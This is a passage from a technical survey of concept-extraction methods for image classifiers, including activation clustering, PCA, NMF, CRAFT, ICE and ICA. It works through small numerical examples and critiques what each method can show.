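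In one application, Posada-Moreno and colleagues trained a network to grade diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. By visual inspection, they matched the most important concept to micro-aneurysms (tiny bulges in blood vessels) and the next to exudates (deposits from leaking vessels). Two further concepts showed blood vessels. Doctors use all of these signs. None of the ten concepts specifically matched large haemorrhages, which doctors also look for, and the researchers conclude that the network doesn't use every cue that experts would. That may be true, but clustering into only ten groups could also have merged haemorrhages with something else. The researchers warn that more complex tasks need more clusters for this reason.

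### Neuro-Activated Superpixels

Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024), in *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations*, used a similar procedure to segment images for saliency methods. These methods score each pixel by its influence on the prediction, and some average the scores over segments to make the result easier to read. The usual segmentation algorithms use only the image, so Boubekki and colleagues clustered the network's activations instead and called the segments Neuro-Activated Superpixels (NAS).

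Like ECLAD, NAS enlarges the activation maps of several layers and joins them. Before joining, it divides each layer's vector u at each pixel by its length and by the number of channels c:

u → u / (‖u‖ × (1 + c))

It then runs k-means, usually with five clusters and on a single image. As with clustering the channels of a single image, the clusters from one image are not linked to those from another. Clustering many images together provides this link but takes more computation.

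Most of the examples come from STL-10, a dataset with ten classes of animals and vehicles. In a photograph of a person in front of a car, NAS put the person in the same segment as the wheels. Boubekki and colleagues' explanation is that STL-10 has no class for humans, so the network was not trained to treat people as relevant. But the person did get a separate segment when NAS used ten clusters with the same layers, or five clusters with some shallower layers included. Even with the same layers and number of clusters, NAS divided the photograph in two different ways because k-means started from different random centres. A single segmentation is therefore weak evidence about what the network ignores.

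Their analysis of a whole class is more informative. They used Ward linkage to cluster the activations of all the training photographs of birds into ten groups. Cluster 8 covered heads, tails, eyes and long feathers, and also a watermark in one photograph. This suggests that the network may process the watermark like a part of a bird, which would be a mistake. But similar activations don't prove that the watermark affects the prediction, and the saliency methods gave conflicting results for the cluster as a whole. In correctly classified photographs, the average LRP score was 0.33 for cluster 8 and 0.18 for the other clusters. The Integrated Gradients scores were almost the same (0.446 against 0.441), and the GCAM++ score was lower for cluster 8 than for the rest (0.37 against 0.43).

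### Comparing how networks were trained

Clustering activations can also help compare networks, because it needs neither labels nor a classifier at the end. In *Explaining the Impact of Training on Vision Models via Activation Clustering*, Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024) applied the procedure, under the new name NAVE, to networks trained in different ways, most of them vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts the image into small square patches and computes a vector for each, so it also has activation pixels, but each vector can contain information from all the other patches.

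To test whether the clusters follow objects, the researchers divided each photograph into five clusters and picked the segment whose bounding box best fitted an annotated object. They then counted how often the overlap exceeded 0.5. The table gives the results on VOC07, a dataset of everyday scenes with objects marked by bounding boxes.

| Network | Training | Images with a matching segment (%) |
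|---|---|---|
| small transformer | none (random weights) | 45.2 |
| small transformer | chest X-rays | 42.8 |
| small transformer | STL-10 | 44.2 |
| small transformer | ImageNet, with labels | 68.7 |
| small transformer | DINO, without labels | 62.7 |
| small transformer | DINOv2, without labels | 66.0 |
| larger transformer | ImageNet, with labels | 44.1 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet, with labels | 52.1 |
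| no network (SLIC) | none | 42–43 |

The most useful comparison is the untrained network, which scores 45 per cent, slightly more than SLIC. Much of this score comes from the selection rule, which uses the true boxes to pick the best segment. Random filters also respond differently to differently coloured areas, so their activations can follow the outlines in an image. A mask can therefore fit an object even if the network has not learned a concept of that object. The evidence of learning is the gap of about 18 to 24 points between the untrained small transformer and the versions trained on ImageNet or by DINO and DINOv2.

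Low scores are harder to interpret. The larger transformer was trained on ImageNet with labels, like the best network in the table, but it scores no better than an untrained small transformer, which Boubekki and colleagues call surprising. It seems more likely that the larger network's activations don't separate into five clusters along the outlines of objects than that it can't tell objects apart. If so, the method measures both how much a network has learned and how it arranges information across positions, and a difference between two architectures could come from either.

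Small differences also call for caution. The researchers also tested registers, extra vectors that give a transformer somewhere to store information about the whole image. They report that registers helped a small DINOv2 network but not a larger one. But their results table shows gains of 1.4 to 2.8 points for the larger network and changes of less than one point in either direction for the small one.

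### How far to trust the masks

Posada-Moreno and colleagues present location as ECLAD's main advantage over ACE, which can detect that a concept is present but does not directly show where it is. An ECLAD mask has a value for each of the 50,176 pixels in an image, but the activations behind it are much less precise. The table shows the four layers of ResNet-18 for a 224 × 224 image. The receptive fields are calculated with the formula of Araujo, Norris and Sim, and the last column applies the scaling from NAS to the same layers.

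| Stage | Grid | Spacing of positions (pixels) | Receptive field (pixels) | Share of ECLAD's channels | Weight in NAS (last stage = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 × 56 | 4 | 43 | 7% | 62 |
| 2 | 28 × 28 | 8 | 99 | 13% | 16 |
| 3 | 14 × 14 | 16 | 211 | 27% | 4 |
| 4 | 7 × 7 | 32 | 435 | 53% | 1 |

In the last stage, each position's receptive field is almost twice as wide as the image. The effective field is smaller but still includes some of the surroundings. The response may also be off-centre. ResNet-18 averages over all positions before it computes the class scores, so training doesn't penalise the network if its response to a wheel appears one position too high. Posada-Moreno and colleagues acknowledge that activations can spread or shift off-centre through the layers, and that mask quality depends on the architecture.

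Another problem is that interpolation creates vectors the network never computed. Suppose two neighbouring positions in the last stage have the vectors (4, 0) and (0, 4), and the cluster centres are (4, 0), (0, 4) and (2, 2). The 32 pixels between the positions gradually blend the two vectors, and the middle 16 are closest to (2, 2). The third concept then appears as a stripe 16 pixels wide, although the network produced nothing like it there. When the researchers ran ECLAD on single deep layers, its concepts had halos. They attribute the halos to the way representations spread through the network, but interpolation could well contribute. They also found that coarser interpolation moved the boundaries of concepts without changing the concepts themselves, so a concept's exact outline depends partly on the interpolation.

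Using more than three layers reduced the halos. The extra sharpness comes from the shallow layers, which have closely spaced positions and respond mainly to edges, colours and textures. A crisp mask of a wheel may therefore combine a deep layer's blurred response to something wheel-like nearby with a shallow layer's sharp response to a change in colour, so it doesn't show that any single layer represents the wheel that precisely.

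How much each layer counts depends on the scaling. The squared distance between two joined descriptors is the sum of the squared distances in the separate layers:

‖d − d′‖² = ‖d₁ − d₁′‖² + ‖d₂ − d₂′‖² + …

ECLAD's formulas don't rescale the layers. If activations differed by the same amount in every channel, the last stage of ResNet-18 would contribute eight times as much to the distance as the first, because it has eight times as many channels. A layer with larger activations would also count for more in the distance, whether or not the network relies on it more.

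NAS corrects for this but seems to go too far. Once every layer's vector has length 1, the number of channels no longer inflates the distance, so also dividing by that number favours the shallow layers. For the same angle between two vectors, the second stage counts about 16 times as much as the fourth. The angles differ between layers too, so the weighting alone doesn't determine which layer dominates. But it does complicate claims about the person and the car, because a separate segment for the person after adding shallower layers may show only that their clothes differ in colour from the car.

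The area a pattern covers also affects the clusters. K-means minimises a sum over all pixels, so a background that covers half of an image influences the centres far more than a 50-pixel defect. A small pattern gets its own cluster only if its descriptors are very different from the rest or if the number of clusters is large enough. ECLAD's micro-aneurysm cluster suggests that this can happen, although the evidence that it represents micro-aneurysms is a visual match.

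One could test a mask directly by altering the photograph inside it, then outside it, and comparing how much each change affects the activations at the masked positions. If replacing the road changes the "wheel" vectors as much as replacing the wheel does, the mask is misleading even when it fits the wheel perfectly.

Even with better masks, membership in a concept would still be all-or-nothing, which Zhang and colleagues criticise in ACE. They factorise the activation pixels instead, so one position can contain several concepts in different amounts.

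## PCA and NMF: rebuilding activations from parts

Matrix decomposition starts from the same table of activations as clustering, with one column per channel and one row per activation pixel, crop or image. The methods look for two smaller tables, U and V, whose product comes close to this table, A:

A ≈ UVᵀ

Each column of V is a concept vector. Each row of U holds the coefficients that give the amount of each concept in the matching row of A. For example, an activation pixel with a coefficient of 3 for a wheel vector v₁ and 1 for a door vector v₂ is rebuilt as 3v₁ + v₂. In statistics, this is a dictionary learning problem, and V is the dictionary.

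### One objective, three constraints

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, show that k-means, PCA and NMF all minimise the same quantity:

‖A − UVᵀ‖²

The reconstruction error is the squared difference between the original and rebuilt activations, summed over all entries of the table. The methods differ only in the values they allow in U and V.

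| | K-means | PCA | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint | one non-zero coefficient per row, equal to 1 | concept vectors of length 1, at right angles to each other (VᵀV = I) | no negative entries in U or V |
| A row with two concepts | becomes the nearest centre | a sum or difference of concepts | a sum of concepts |
| Negative values | none, if the activations have none | possible in U, in V and in the rebuilt activations | none |
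| A pattern equally strong in every row | part of every centre | disappears with the mean, if PCA subtracts it | a concept of its own, or mixed into others |

Requiring PCA's directions to be perpendicular doesn't increase its error. One can rewrite any product UVᵀ with perpendicular unit vectors by adjusting the coefficients, so PCA can produce any reconstruction that k-means or NMF can with the same k, and its error can't be larger than theirs. But a small error is no evidence that PCA's particular directions mean anything, because many other sets of vectors rebuild the activations equally well.

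Negative values matter because most convolutional networks replace negative activations with zero. If PCA rebuilds an activation as −0.3, the later layers receive a kind of input they never received in training. K-means avoids this because each centre is an average of real activations. Fel and colleagues go further and argue that k-means always stays within the range of the observed data. That seems too strong, because the average of a wheel vector and a road vector may be unlike anything the network computes.

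A pattern that is equally strong in every row has no variance, and PCA usually removes it at the start by subtracting the average row. Fel and colleagues give the example of a dog's head, which PCA may not identify as important to the class if every photograph of a dog shows one. This depends on what each row represents. If each row is the average of a whole photograph, the head adds a similar amount to every row, whereas if each row is an activation pixel, the head fills only some positions, so it varies a lot and PCA can pick it up.

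### Six activation pixels

Suppose a layer has two channels, one for wheels and one for road, and produces six activation pixels: (4, 0), (2, 0), (0, 4), (0, 2), (3, 3) and (1, 1). The first two contain only wheel, the next two only road, and the last two equal amounts of both. All three methods look for two concepts.

PCA subtracts the mean, (1.67, 1.67), and finds (1, −1)/√2 as the direction of greatest variance, which accounts for 75 per cent of the total. This direction is a contrast, wheel minus road. The wheel pixels have coefficients of 2.83 and 1.41, the road pixels −2.83 and −1.41, and both mixed pixels have zero, although one contains three times as much wheel as the other. The second direction, (1, 1)/√2, measures the total amount of wheel and road. Neither direction represents wheel or road alone, even though together they rebuild the data perfectly. If PCA keeps only the contrast,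 it rebuilds (4, 0) as (3.67, −0.33), with a negative amount of road. Without subtracting the mean, PCA finds the same two directions in the opposite order.

NMF recovers the two axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and also rebuilds the pixels without error. No other two directions would work here. The pixel (4, 0) has a zero in the road channel, and non-negative parts can't cancel each other, so every concept used to rebuild it must have a zero there too. The same reasoning applied to (0, 4) gives the other axis.

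K-means leaves a squared error of 13 and has two equally good solutions. In one, the wheel pixels have their own centre at (3, 0) and the other four pixels share a centre at (1, 2.5). The other solution is the mirror image, with centres at (0, 3) and (2.5, 1). K-means therefore rebuilds the mixed pixel (3, 3) as mostly road in the first solution and mostly wheel in the second.

The example uses two components for a layer with two channels, so it doesn't compress anything. It shows which directions each method finds, but not how well the method would summarise 2,048 channels with 25 concepts.

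K-means and NMF are more closely related than these results suggest. Fel and colleagues note that NMF becomes equivalent to k-means with an added right-angle constraint, which they place on V. To group rows, though, the constraint has to apply to the columns of U. Two columns without negative entries are at right angles only if they are never both positive in the same row, so each row has at most one concept. This version is still a little more flexible than k-means because the coefficient can vary. A faint and a strong wheel can share a concept, and the error in the example falls from 13 to about 5.9.

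### How NMF finds its answer

PCA has a direct solution, but NMF has to improve U and V step by step. Lee and Seung (2000), in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*, analysed algorithms that do this by multiplication. For the squared error, in the notation used here, the rule is:

U ← U ∘ (AV) / (UVᵀV)

V ← V ∘ (AᵀU) / (VUᵀU)

The multiplication ∘ and the division are done entry by entry. For a single coefficient, the numerator is the dot product of the concept vector with the actual activation pixel, and the denominator is the concept vector's dot product with the rebuilt pixel. If the rebuilt pixel contains too little of the concept, the ratio is above 1 and the coefficient grows.

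Suppose the pixel is (4, 0), the concept vectors are (1, 0) and (1, 1), and both coefficients start at 1. The rebuilt pixel is then (2, 1), with a squared error of 5. The concept vectors' dot products with the actual pixel are both 4, and their dot products with the rebuilt pixel are 2 and 3. Multiplying each coefficient by the ratio of its two dot products gives 1 × 4/2 = 2 and 1 × 4/3 = 1.33. The rebuilt pixel becomes (3.33, 1.33), and the squared error falls to 2.2. Further steps move the rebuilt pixel closer to (4, 0).

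If all entries start positive, they never become negative, because the rule only multiplies them by nonnegative ratios. Lee and Seung proved that the error never rises from one step to the next, but this doesn't guarantee the best possible answer. With U or V fixed, the error has a single minimum value as the other table varies. When both vary, the error can have several local minima, and the starting values determine which one the algorithm ends up in.

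### When several answers fit equally well

Different sets of concepts may reach the same lowest possible error. If we remove the four pure pixels from the example, only (3, 3) and (1, 1) remain. The axes still rebuild both pixels exactly, but so do the vectors (2, 1) and (1, 2), with coefficients of 1 each for (3, 3) and 1/3 each for (1, 1). Many other pairs would also work, since they only need to enclose the diagonal through both pixels.

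These pixels lie on a single line, so one concept is enough to rebuild them. But the problem remains if we add (3, 1) and (1, 3), which don't lie on that line. We can rebuild all four pixels from either the axes or the vectors (3, 1) and (1, 3). With the second pair, the concept labeled "wheel" always includes some road.

The separation therefore depended mostly on the pure pixels. In real data, NMF is most likely to separate wheel from road if some rows contain one without the other, so what each row represents probably matters a good deal. An average over a whole photograph of a van will almost always contain both, whereas a single position might contain only a wheel, although the wide receptive fields of late layers make this less likely. Limiting the probing set to one class can also make separation harder, because the data then provide no basis for separating things that always occur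 together in that class.

The scale of each concept vector is also ambiguous, but this is harmless. Doubling a vector and halving its coefficients leaves their product unchanged, so coefficients can be compared between concepts only after fixing the lengths of the vectors.

### Factorising one image at a time

Some of the first uses of NMF on activations treated each photograph separately. In *Explaining Distributed Neural Activations via Unsupervised Learning* (2017), Kolouri, Martin and Hoffmann applied it to the last convolutional layer of VGG-19, using a table with a row for each position and a column for each of the 512 channels. They used elastic NMF, which penalises the size of the entries in both of the tables NMF produces and so pushes small entries to zero. They kept enough components to preserve 95 per cent of the variation in the activations, which took seven for driving-related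 photographs and five for a dataset of cars.

Here NMF is used only to locate regions of interest. Each column of U forms a small map of the image, usually with a few compact blobs, and a blob detector turns these into patches of the photograph. The network then processes each patch, and the researchers average the activations of several layers over positions to get a vector of 1,472 numbers per patch. They cluster the vectors from all images with a method that learns a compressed version of the data and the clusters together. The clusters contained patches showing car wheels, bicycle wheels, road, legs, hands and hats, although the network had no labels for these parts.

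Kolouri and colleagues also counted how often each cluster appeared in an image and gave the counts to a classifier along with the network's own features. This reduced classification error by 42.5 per cent on average. The result shows that the clusters contain useful information, but not that the network uses it, because the counts come from close-up patches and several layers, which were not available for the original prediction.

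*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), which explores visual interfaces for the network GoogLeNet, also factorises one image at a time, to reduce tens of thousands of activations to a few groups that a person can take in at once. Each group combines a set of positions with a set of channels, and the interface shows where the group is active and what its channels respond to. The article uses NMF because its groups seemed more independent and meaningful than those found without the non-negativity constraint. It reports this as experience rather than a measurement, and notes that the constraint makes the groups less efficient at representing the activations.

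The article also points out that one can factorise gradients or attributions instead of activations. Factorising activations describes what the network detected, while gradients of the class score describe what would change its output, and attributions (roughly, activation times gradient) describe what produced the present output. Using gradients or attributions would make importance part of the search for concepts, whereas most methods in this field compute it afterwards.

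*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* computes new groups for every image and warns that reusing them on another image wouldn't work well. A group's positions won't carry over, because objects appear in different places in different images. Its mixture of channels could apply to other images, but it was fitted to only one, so it may not work for the rest. Finding concepts that recur across images requires factorising the activations of many images together.

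### PCA across images: Deep Descriptor Transforming

*Deep Descriptor Transforming for Image Co-Localization* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) uses PCA to find an object that a set of photographs has in common. For example, given a set of aeroplane pictures, the method (DDT) draws a box around the aeroplane in each one. It uses a network trained on ImageNet and needs no training boxes.

DDT collects the activation pixels of all the photographs from the last convolutional layer of VGG-19 and computes their mean x̄. It then finds the direction ξ in which the activation pixels vary most. Each position (i, j) gets the value

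p(i, j) = ξ · (x(i, j) − x̄)

DDT treats positions with a positive value as the object and those with a negative value as background. It enlarges the map of these values to the size of the photograph, keeps the largest connected positive region and draws the smallest box that contains it. If the map has no positive values, DDT labels the object absent.

PCA tends to find contrasts, which was a weakness in the six-pixel example but is useful here. If one channel responds to aeroplanes and the other to sky, the direction (1, −1)/√2 gives aeroplanes positive values and sky negative ones. Using all the photographs together also helps. Wei and colleagues compare DDT with an older method that adds up the channels within a single image. In a photograph from the bicycle class, the older method also highlighted a person and a sign, while DDT highlighted the bicycle.

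Treating positive values as the object is less justified than the paper suggests. Wei and colleagues reason that positive values indicate what the images have in common, but aeroplane photographs also have sky in common. PCA doesn't determine the sign either, because if ξ is a direction of greatest variance, so is −ξ, and swapping them labels the sky as the object. The method therefore depends on a convention or an extra check.

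Because DDT subtracts the mean, its values over the whole set of images always add up to zero. Some regions will therefore be above the threshold of zero even if the photographs are unrelated, so DDT can't detect that a set has no common object. It can only pick out individual images that don't fit the rest.

### NMF across images: Deep Feature Factorization

Separating an object from its background takes only one direction. To find several parts at once, Collins, Achanta and Süsstrunk (2018), in *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery*, replaced PCA with NMF. They argue that PCA components are hard to interpret individually because PCA's positive and negative entries cancel each other.

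Deep Feature Factorization (DFF) stacks the activation pixels of all the images into one table, A. For 20 images with a 14 × 14 grid and 512 channels, A would have 3,920 rows and 512 columns. NMF with k = 4 gives a 512 × 4 matrix V, whose columns are four concept vectors shared by all the images, and a 3,920 × 4 matrix U. Each column of U contains one number for every position in every image, so splitting it by image and reshaping each piece into a 14 × 14 grid gives 20 heat maps for that concept. DFF enlarges the maps to the size of the photographs by bilinear interpolation.

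DFF ignores the order of the rows, so it doesn't use information about which positions are neighbours or which image they come from. Any compact shape in a heat map therefore comes from similar activations at nearby positions, not from a rule that favours compact shapes. But such similarity is likely anyway, because neighbouring positions have overlapping receptive fields.

Collins and colleagues ran DFF on small sets of related photographs with increasing values of k, the number of concepts. In pictures of a gymnast, one concept covered most of her body. With two, DFF separated her midsection from her limbs. With three, it also separated her arms from her legs, and with four, it added the balance beam. Similar divisions appeared for pyramids and the Taj Mahal, which aren't ImageNet classes, and in a set of only five photographs. The researchers take this as evidence that the network arranges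 parts in a hierarchy.

This evidence is stronger than it would be for a method that splits existing groups, because NMF starts over at each k and nothing forces the new parts to fit inside the old ones. Zhang and colleagues contrast this with PCA, which keeps its earlier directions and adds another. But with NMF, a hierarchy may also fail to appear, and a user who raises k from 10 to 11 may lose a concept that seemed well established. Collins and colleagues acknowledge that even k = 1 could highlight the background instead of the object.

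DFF's heat maps have the same low resolution as the layer they come from. For some tests, the researchers sharpened them with a conditional random field, which moves a region's borders towards edges in the photograph. This outlines objects better, but the extra precision comes from the image, not the activations, much as in ECLAD's masks.

DFF isn't tied to any class, which is how it can find pyramids, but it has no measure of how important a part is to the prediction. Such a measure is the main addition of ICE, the method of Zhang and colleagues.

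### ICE: from concepts back to predictions

ICE (Invertible Concept-based Explanations), by Zhang and colleagues, also applies NMF to the activation pixels of many images. The images normally come from one class and the activations from the last convolutional layer. Unlike DFF, ICE then divides the network at the chosen layer into a lower half, which turns an image into activations, and an upper half, which turns activations into class scores.

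For a new image, ICE keeps the concept vectors in V fixed and looks only for the non-negative coefficients that rebuild its activation pixels best. The inverse step then multiplies the coefficients by the concept vectors and puts the rebuilt activations back into the upper half of the network:

image → A → U → UVᵀ → class scores

Comparing these scores with the original ones shows how much the concepts leave out. ACE lacks this test, which also works for k-means and PCA. In ICE's experiments, PCA preserved the predictions best, with NMF close behind.

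At the last convolutional layer of a network such as ResNet-50, ICE can also split a class score exactly into contributions from the concepts and a remainder. Let w be the weights of a class, b its constant and E = A − UVᵀ the part of the activations that the concepts leave out. For one image, the class score is exactly

score = mean(U)Vᵀw + mean(E)w + b

where the means run over the positions. The weight of each concept is its importance score, the matching entry in Vᵀw. Multiplying it by the concept's average coefficient in one image gives its contribution to that image's score. ICE can therefore present a prediction as a sum, such as so much for the ears and so much for the fur, plus a remainder that belongs to no concept. In earlier layers, this sum is only approximate.

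However, the weights are exact only for a given set of concept vectors, and NMF may have several solutions. Suppose an image consists of the two mixed pixels (3, 3) and (1, 1), and the class has the weights (3, −1) and a constant of zero. The average activation is (2, 2), so the score is 4. If NMF returns the wheel and road axes, wheel contributes 6 and road −2. If it returns (2, 1) and (1, 2), the contributions are 3.33 and 0.67. Both explanations add up exactly to the score, but road counts against the class in the first, while the mostly-road concept counts slightly in its favour in the second. We can't use the exact sum or the inverse step to choose between them, because both sets of concepts rebuild the same activations.

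Zhang and colleagues also suggest a more drastic use of the inverse step. Where explanations have to be correct, one could make predictions from the rebuilt activations instead of the original ones and accept some loss of accuracy. This would eliminate the remainder E, but the ambiguity about the concepts would remain.

### CRAFT: crops and concepts within concepts

ICE and DFF both treat each position as a row. *CRAFT* (Concept Recursive Activation FacTorization), published by Fel, Picard and colleagues in 2023, instead uses pieces of the photograph, as ACE did. It replaces ACE's segments with crops and k-means with NMF.

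CRAFT gathers the images that the network assigns to a class, whether or not they have that label. These are better for explaining the network than the labelled images because they include its mistakes. CRAFT cuts rectangular crops from these images, enlarges them to the input size and runs them through the network. Since modern networks often train on crops, this should disturb them less than ACE's grey padding. CRAFT then averages the activations over positions, so each crop gives one row, and applies NMF to the resulting table. The experiments used k = 25. For the class "chain saw", the concepts seemed to show the engine, the blade, a person's head, vegetation, jeans and a tree trunk.

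To describe a new image, CRAFT keeps the concept vectors fixed and solves for the coefficients, as ICE does. Fel and colleagues criticise ICE for treating grass at the top of a photograph and grass at the bottom as different concepts. This criticism seems inconsistent with ICE's procedure, which, like DFF's, uses the same concept vectors at every position. ICE can therefore separate the two only if the network's activations for them differ, and in that case the difference may remain after averaging over a crop.

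A crop can also contain more than one concept. For example, a crop that shows a wheel on a road produces a mixed row, and concepts that are always mixed are hard to separate with NMF, as the example with the pure pixels removed shows. Small crops make pure rows more likely, but they also remove surroundings that the network might use.

CRAFT uses recursion to address the choice of layer. In late layers, activations for images of the same class become increasingly similar, because the network has to separate the classes with a linear layer at the end. Different patterns may therefore merge into one concept that makes no sense to a viewer. When this happens, CRAFT takes the 10 per cent of crops with the largest coefficients for the concept and applies NMF to their activations in an earlier layer, which splits the concept into sub-concepts. The user can repeat the procedure. In the paper's psychological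 experiments, participants generally found sub-concepts somewhat more coherent than their parents.

The link between a parent concept and its sub-concepts is fairly loose. CRAFT selects crops by their parent concept but then factorises everything in them. If the parent concept is a parachute and most of the crops also contain sky, one of the sub-concepts may well be sky, even if sky didn't contribute to the parent's coefficient. A tree of concepts made this way shows what tends to appear in the same crops, not necessarily how the network builds one concept from others.

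### Sobol indices

CRAFT measures importance with total Sobol indices, which come from the study of how uncertain inputs affect a model's output. Fel and colleagues prefer them to TCAV's derivatives because derivatives describe only the effects of tiny changes and become noisy when many layers lie between the concept and the output.

The method multiplies each concept's coefficients by a random number M between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations and lets the rest of the network compute the score Y. A value of 0 removes the concept and a value of 1 leaves it alone. Repeating this many times shows how much the score varies. The total Sobol index of concept i is

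S(i) = E[Var(Y | all M except M(i))] / Var(Y)

In the numerator, the numbers for the other concepts stay fixed while M(i) varies, and E averages the resulting variance over many settings of those numbers. The index is the share of the variation that involves concept i, alone or with other concepts.

With the contributions of 6 and −2 from the ICE example, the score is Y = 6M(1) − 2M(2). The variance of each term is proportional to the square of its contribution, so the Sobol indices are 36/40 = 0.9 and 4/40 = 0.1. Because squaring removes the minus sign, a Sobol index measures how much a concept matters but not whether it raises or lowers the score. For the last layer of a network like ResNet-50, ICE's weights are therefore simpler and more informative.

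The advantage appears when concepts interact. Suppose a score depends on the product M(1) × M(2), as it might if a high score required both a wheel and a door. Each index is then 4/7, or about 0.57, and the two add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction. A method that tested one concept at a time could easily miss the interaction, for example by removing the wheel from an image that has no door.

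Sobol indices still depend on how realistic the altered activations are. Halving the strength of the road concept in a photograph of a van may produce activations that no photograph would, and the network's response to them may be unreliable. The random numbers also never exceed 1, so CRAFT tests what happens when a concept becomes weaker, but not when it becomes stronger or appears where it was absent.

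### Heat maps when the positions are gone

DFF and ICE can show a concept on an image by arranging its coefficients in a grid. CRAFT has only one coefficient per concept for each crop or image, so it has to find the location afterwards. It calculates how the coefficient would change if the pixels changed, then uses an ordinary saliency method, such as Grad-CAM, to turn the result into a heat map.

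The coefficient is hard to differentiate because it comes from a search for the best fit rather than a simple formula. Fel and colleagues solve this with implicit differentiation. At the best fit, the coefficients satisfy certain equations, and if the activations change slightly, the coefficients must change so that the equations still hold. This lets them calculate the derivative from the final fit without retracing the search.

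For example, if the concept vectors are (2, 1) and (1, 2) and both coefficients are positive, the first coefficient is (2a₁ − a₂)/3, where a₁ and a₂ are the activations of the two channels. It therefore rises with a₁ and falls with a₂. If the concept vectors are the axes instead, the first coefficient is a₁, and the second channel has no effect on it. The ambiguity of NMF therefore affects the heat maps too, since the same activations can produce a map with or without the influence of the road. If a coefficient stays at zero under small changes in the activations, its derivative is zero and there is nothing to display.

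A map based on derivatives shows which pixels affect the coefficient, while a coefficient map from DFF or ICE shows where the activations resemble the concept. If the network recognises a wheel partly from the road below it, the derivative map may highlight the road, but the coefficient map would mark only the positions where the wheel vector appears.

### Several layers at once, and negative activations

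CRAFT moves from layer to layer, whereas Saini and Papalexakis's *Multi-aspect Matrix Factorization based Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks* factorises the image pixels and several layers together, with one shared table of coefficients. If an image has a high coefficient for a concept, the concept is present in its pixels and in every chosen layer, and each layer has its own vector for it. Saini and Papalexakis applied this to a small ResNet, using 20 concepts, and ranked the images by their coefficients.

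The shared coefficients make it easy to see which neurons in different layers belong together. But each image has only one coefficient per concept, while the pixels and activations keep their positions. The same dog therefore produces different patterns on the left and right of an image. This makes the approach better suited to small, centred photographs than to varied scenes. As in ECLAD, layers with more or larger activations can also have more influence on the result.

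All these uses of NMF require activations that are never negative, which excludes many layers in newer networks. Saini and Papalexakis mention semi-NMF as an alternative, which keeps the coefficients non-negative but allows negative numbers in the concept vectors. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* describes the same idea for language models, where it groups neurons that are active together. However, semi-NMF lets concepts cancel each other again. In the six-pixel example, the zero in (4, 0) ruled out any road in that pixel, but with semi-NMF a zero could also be the sum of a positive and a negative amount.

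## ICA, subspaces and larger dictionaries

Independent component analysis (ICA) also rebuilds activations as A ≈ UVᵀ, but it allows negative numbers in both U and V. To choose between equally good reconstructions, it assumes the coefficients are statistically independent, so knowing how much wheel an activation pixel contains tells you nothing about how much road it contains.

### Centre, whiten, rotate

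Suppose a layer with two channels represents wheels by the vector (2, 1) and road by (1, 2). Each concept appears in half of the activation pixels, independently of the other, so the four possible combinations are equally common. NMF can't identify these two vectors, because the axes (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstruct all four combinations just as well. ICA can find them in three steps.

| Content | Activation | Centred | Whitened | Rotated |
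|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither | (0, 0) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (−1.41, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| wheel | (2, 1) | (0.5, −0.5) | (0, −1.41) | (1, −1) |
| road | (1, 2) | (−0.5, 0.5) | (0, 1.41) | (−1, 1) |
| both | (3, 3) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1.41, 0) | (1, 1) |

Centring subtracts the mean, (1.5, 1.5). Whitening starts with PCA, which finds the directions (1, 1)/√2 and (−1, 1)/√2, and then divides each coefficient by its standard deviation (1.5 and 0.5) so that both have variance 1. The whitened coefficients are uncorrelated but still dependent, because when the first is 1.41 the second must be 0. Rotating the points by 45 degrees removes the dependence. The first coefficient is then 1 for pixels with a wheel and −1 for pixels without one, and it carries no information about the road.

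The algorithm has to find this angle without knowing which pixels contain wheels. A mixture of independent quantities tends to look more like a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, than the quantities themselves do. ICA therefore searches for the rotation that makes the coefficients least Gaussian. One measure is kurtosis,

E(x⁴)/E(x²)² − 3

which is zero for a Gaussian. In the example, it is −1 before the rotation and −2 after it, and no other angle takes it further from zero. Undoing the whitening then turns the two axes into the concept vectors (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), which have the right directions but half the original length.

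PCA can't take the last step. It ranks directions by variance, and after whitening every direction has the same variance.

### When ICA has only one answer

*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) sets out the conditions under which different methods can recover concepts. For ICA, the activations must be a linear mixture of the concepts, with no more concepts than channels. The coefficients must be independent, and at most one of them may be Gaussian. If we also fix each coefficient's variance at 1, only the order and signs of the concepts remain undetermined. The proof assumes unlimited data.

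The Gaussian condition is needed because whitened Gaussian coefficients form a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation. The sign of each direction is arbitrary, so ICA can't distinguish "wheel" from "absence of wheel", and someone has to look at the images at both ends. The scale is also arbitrary, as it is in NMF.

Dependence between concepts is probably the most serious problem for ICA in vision. Suppose that wheels in the example never appear without road, and that (0, 0), (1, 2) and (3, 3) are equally common. After whitening, the points form an equilateral triangle. The kurtosis is then −1.5 at every angle, so it cannot be used to choose a rotation, although an algorithm would still return one.

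Real activations are likely to break ICA's independence assumption, whether each row is a whole photograph or a single position. Wheels and roads tend to occur in the same photographs, but at a single position they tend to exclude each other, because a wheel that fills the position leaves less room for road.

### PCA and ICA on a network's outputs

The clearest comparison of PCA and ICA in an image classifier is in *Unsupervised Learning on Neural Network Outputs* (Lu, 2015), which uses the classifier's class outputs. Lu ran the roughly 1.28 million ImageNet training photographs through GoogLeNet and collected 1,000 numbers for each, one per class. (AlexNet gave similar results.) These numbers carry information about the other classes as well as the winning one. For example, a photograph of a dog might get a tiny probability for "cat" and a much smaller one for "car".

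Lu looked for components that group similar classes. To compare the methods, he picked a class, found the component with the largest value for it, and listed the classes with the next-largest values on that component.

| Class | Next classes with PCA | Next classes with ICA |
|---|---|---|
| mosque | shoji (a paper screen), trimaran, fire screen, aircraft carrier | barn, planetarium, dome, palace |
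| killer whale | beaver, valley, otter, loggerhead turtle | grey whale, dugong, leatherback turtle, sea lion |
| zebra | tiger, chickadee, school bus, yellow lady's slipper | tiger, triceratops, prairie chicken, warthog |

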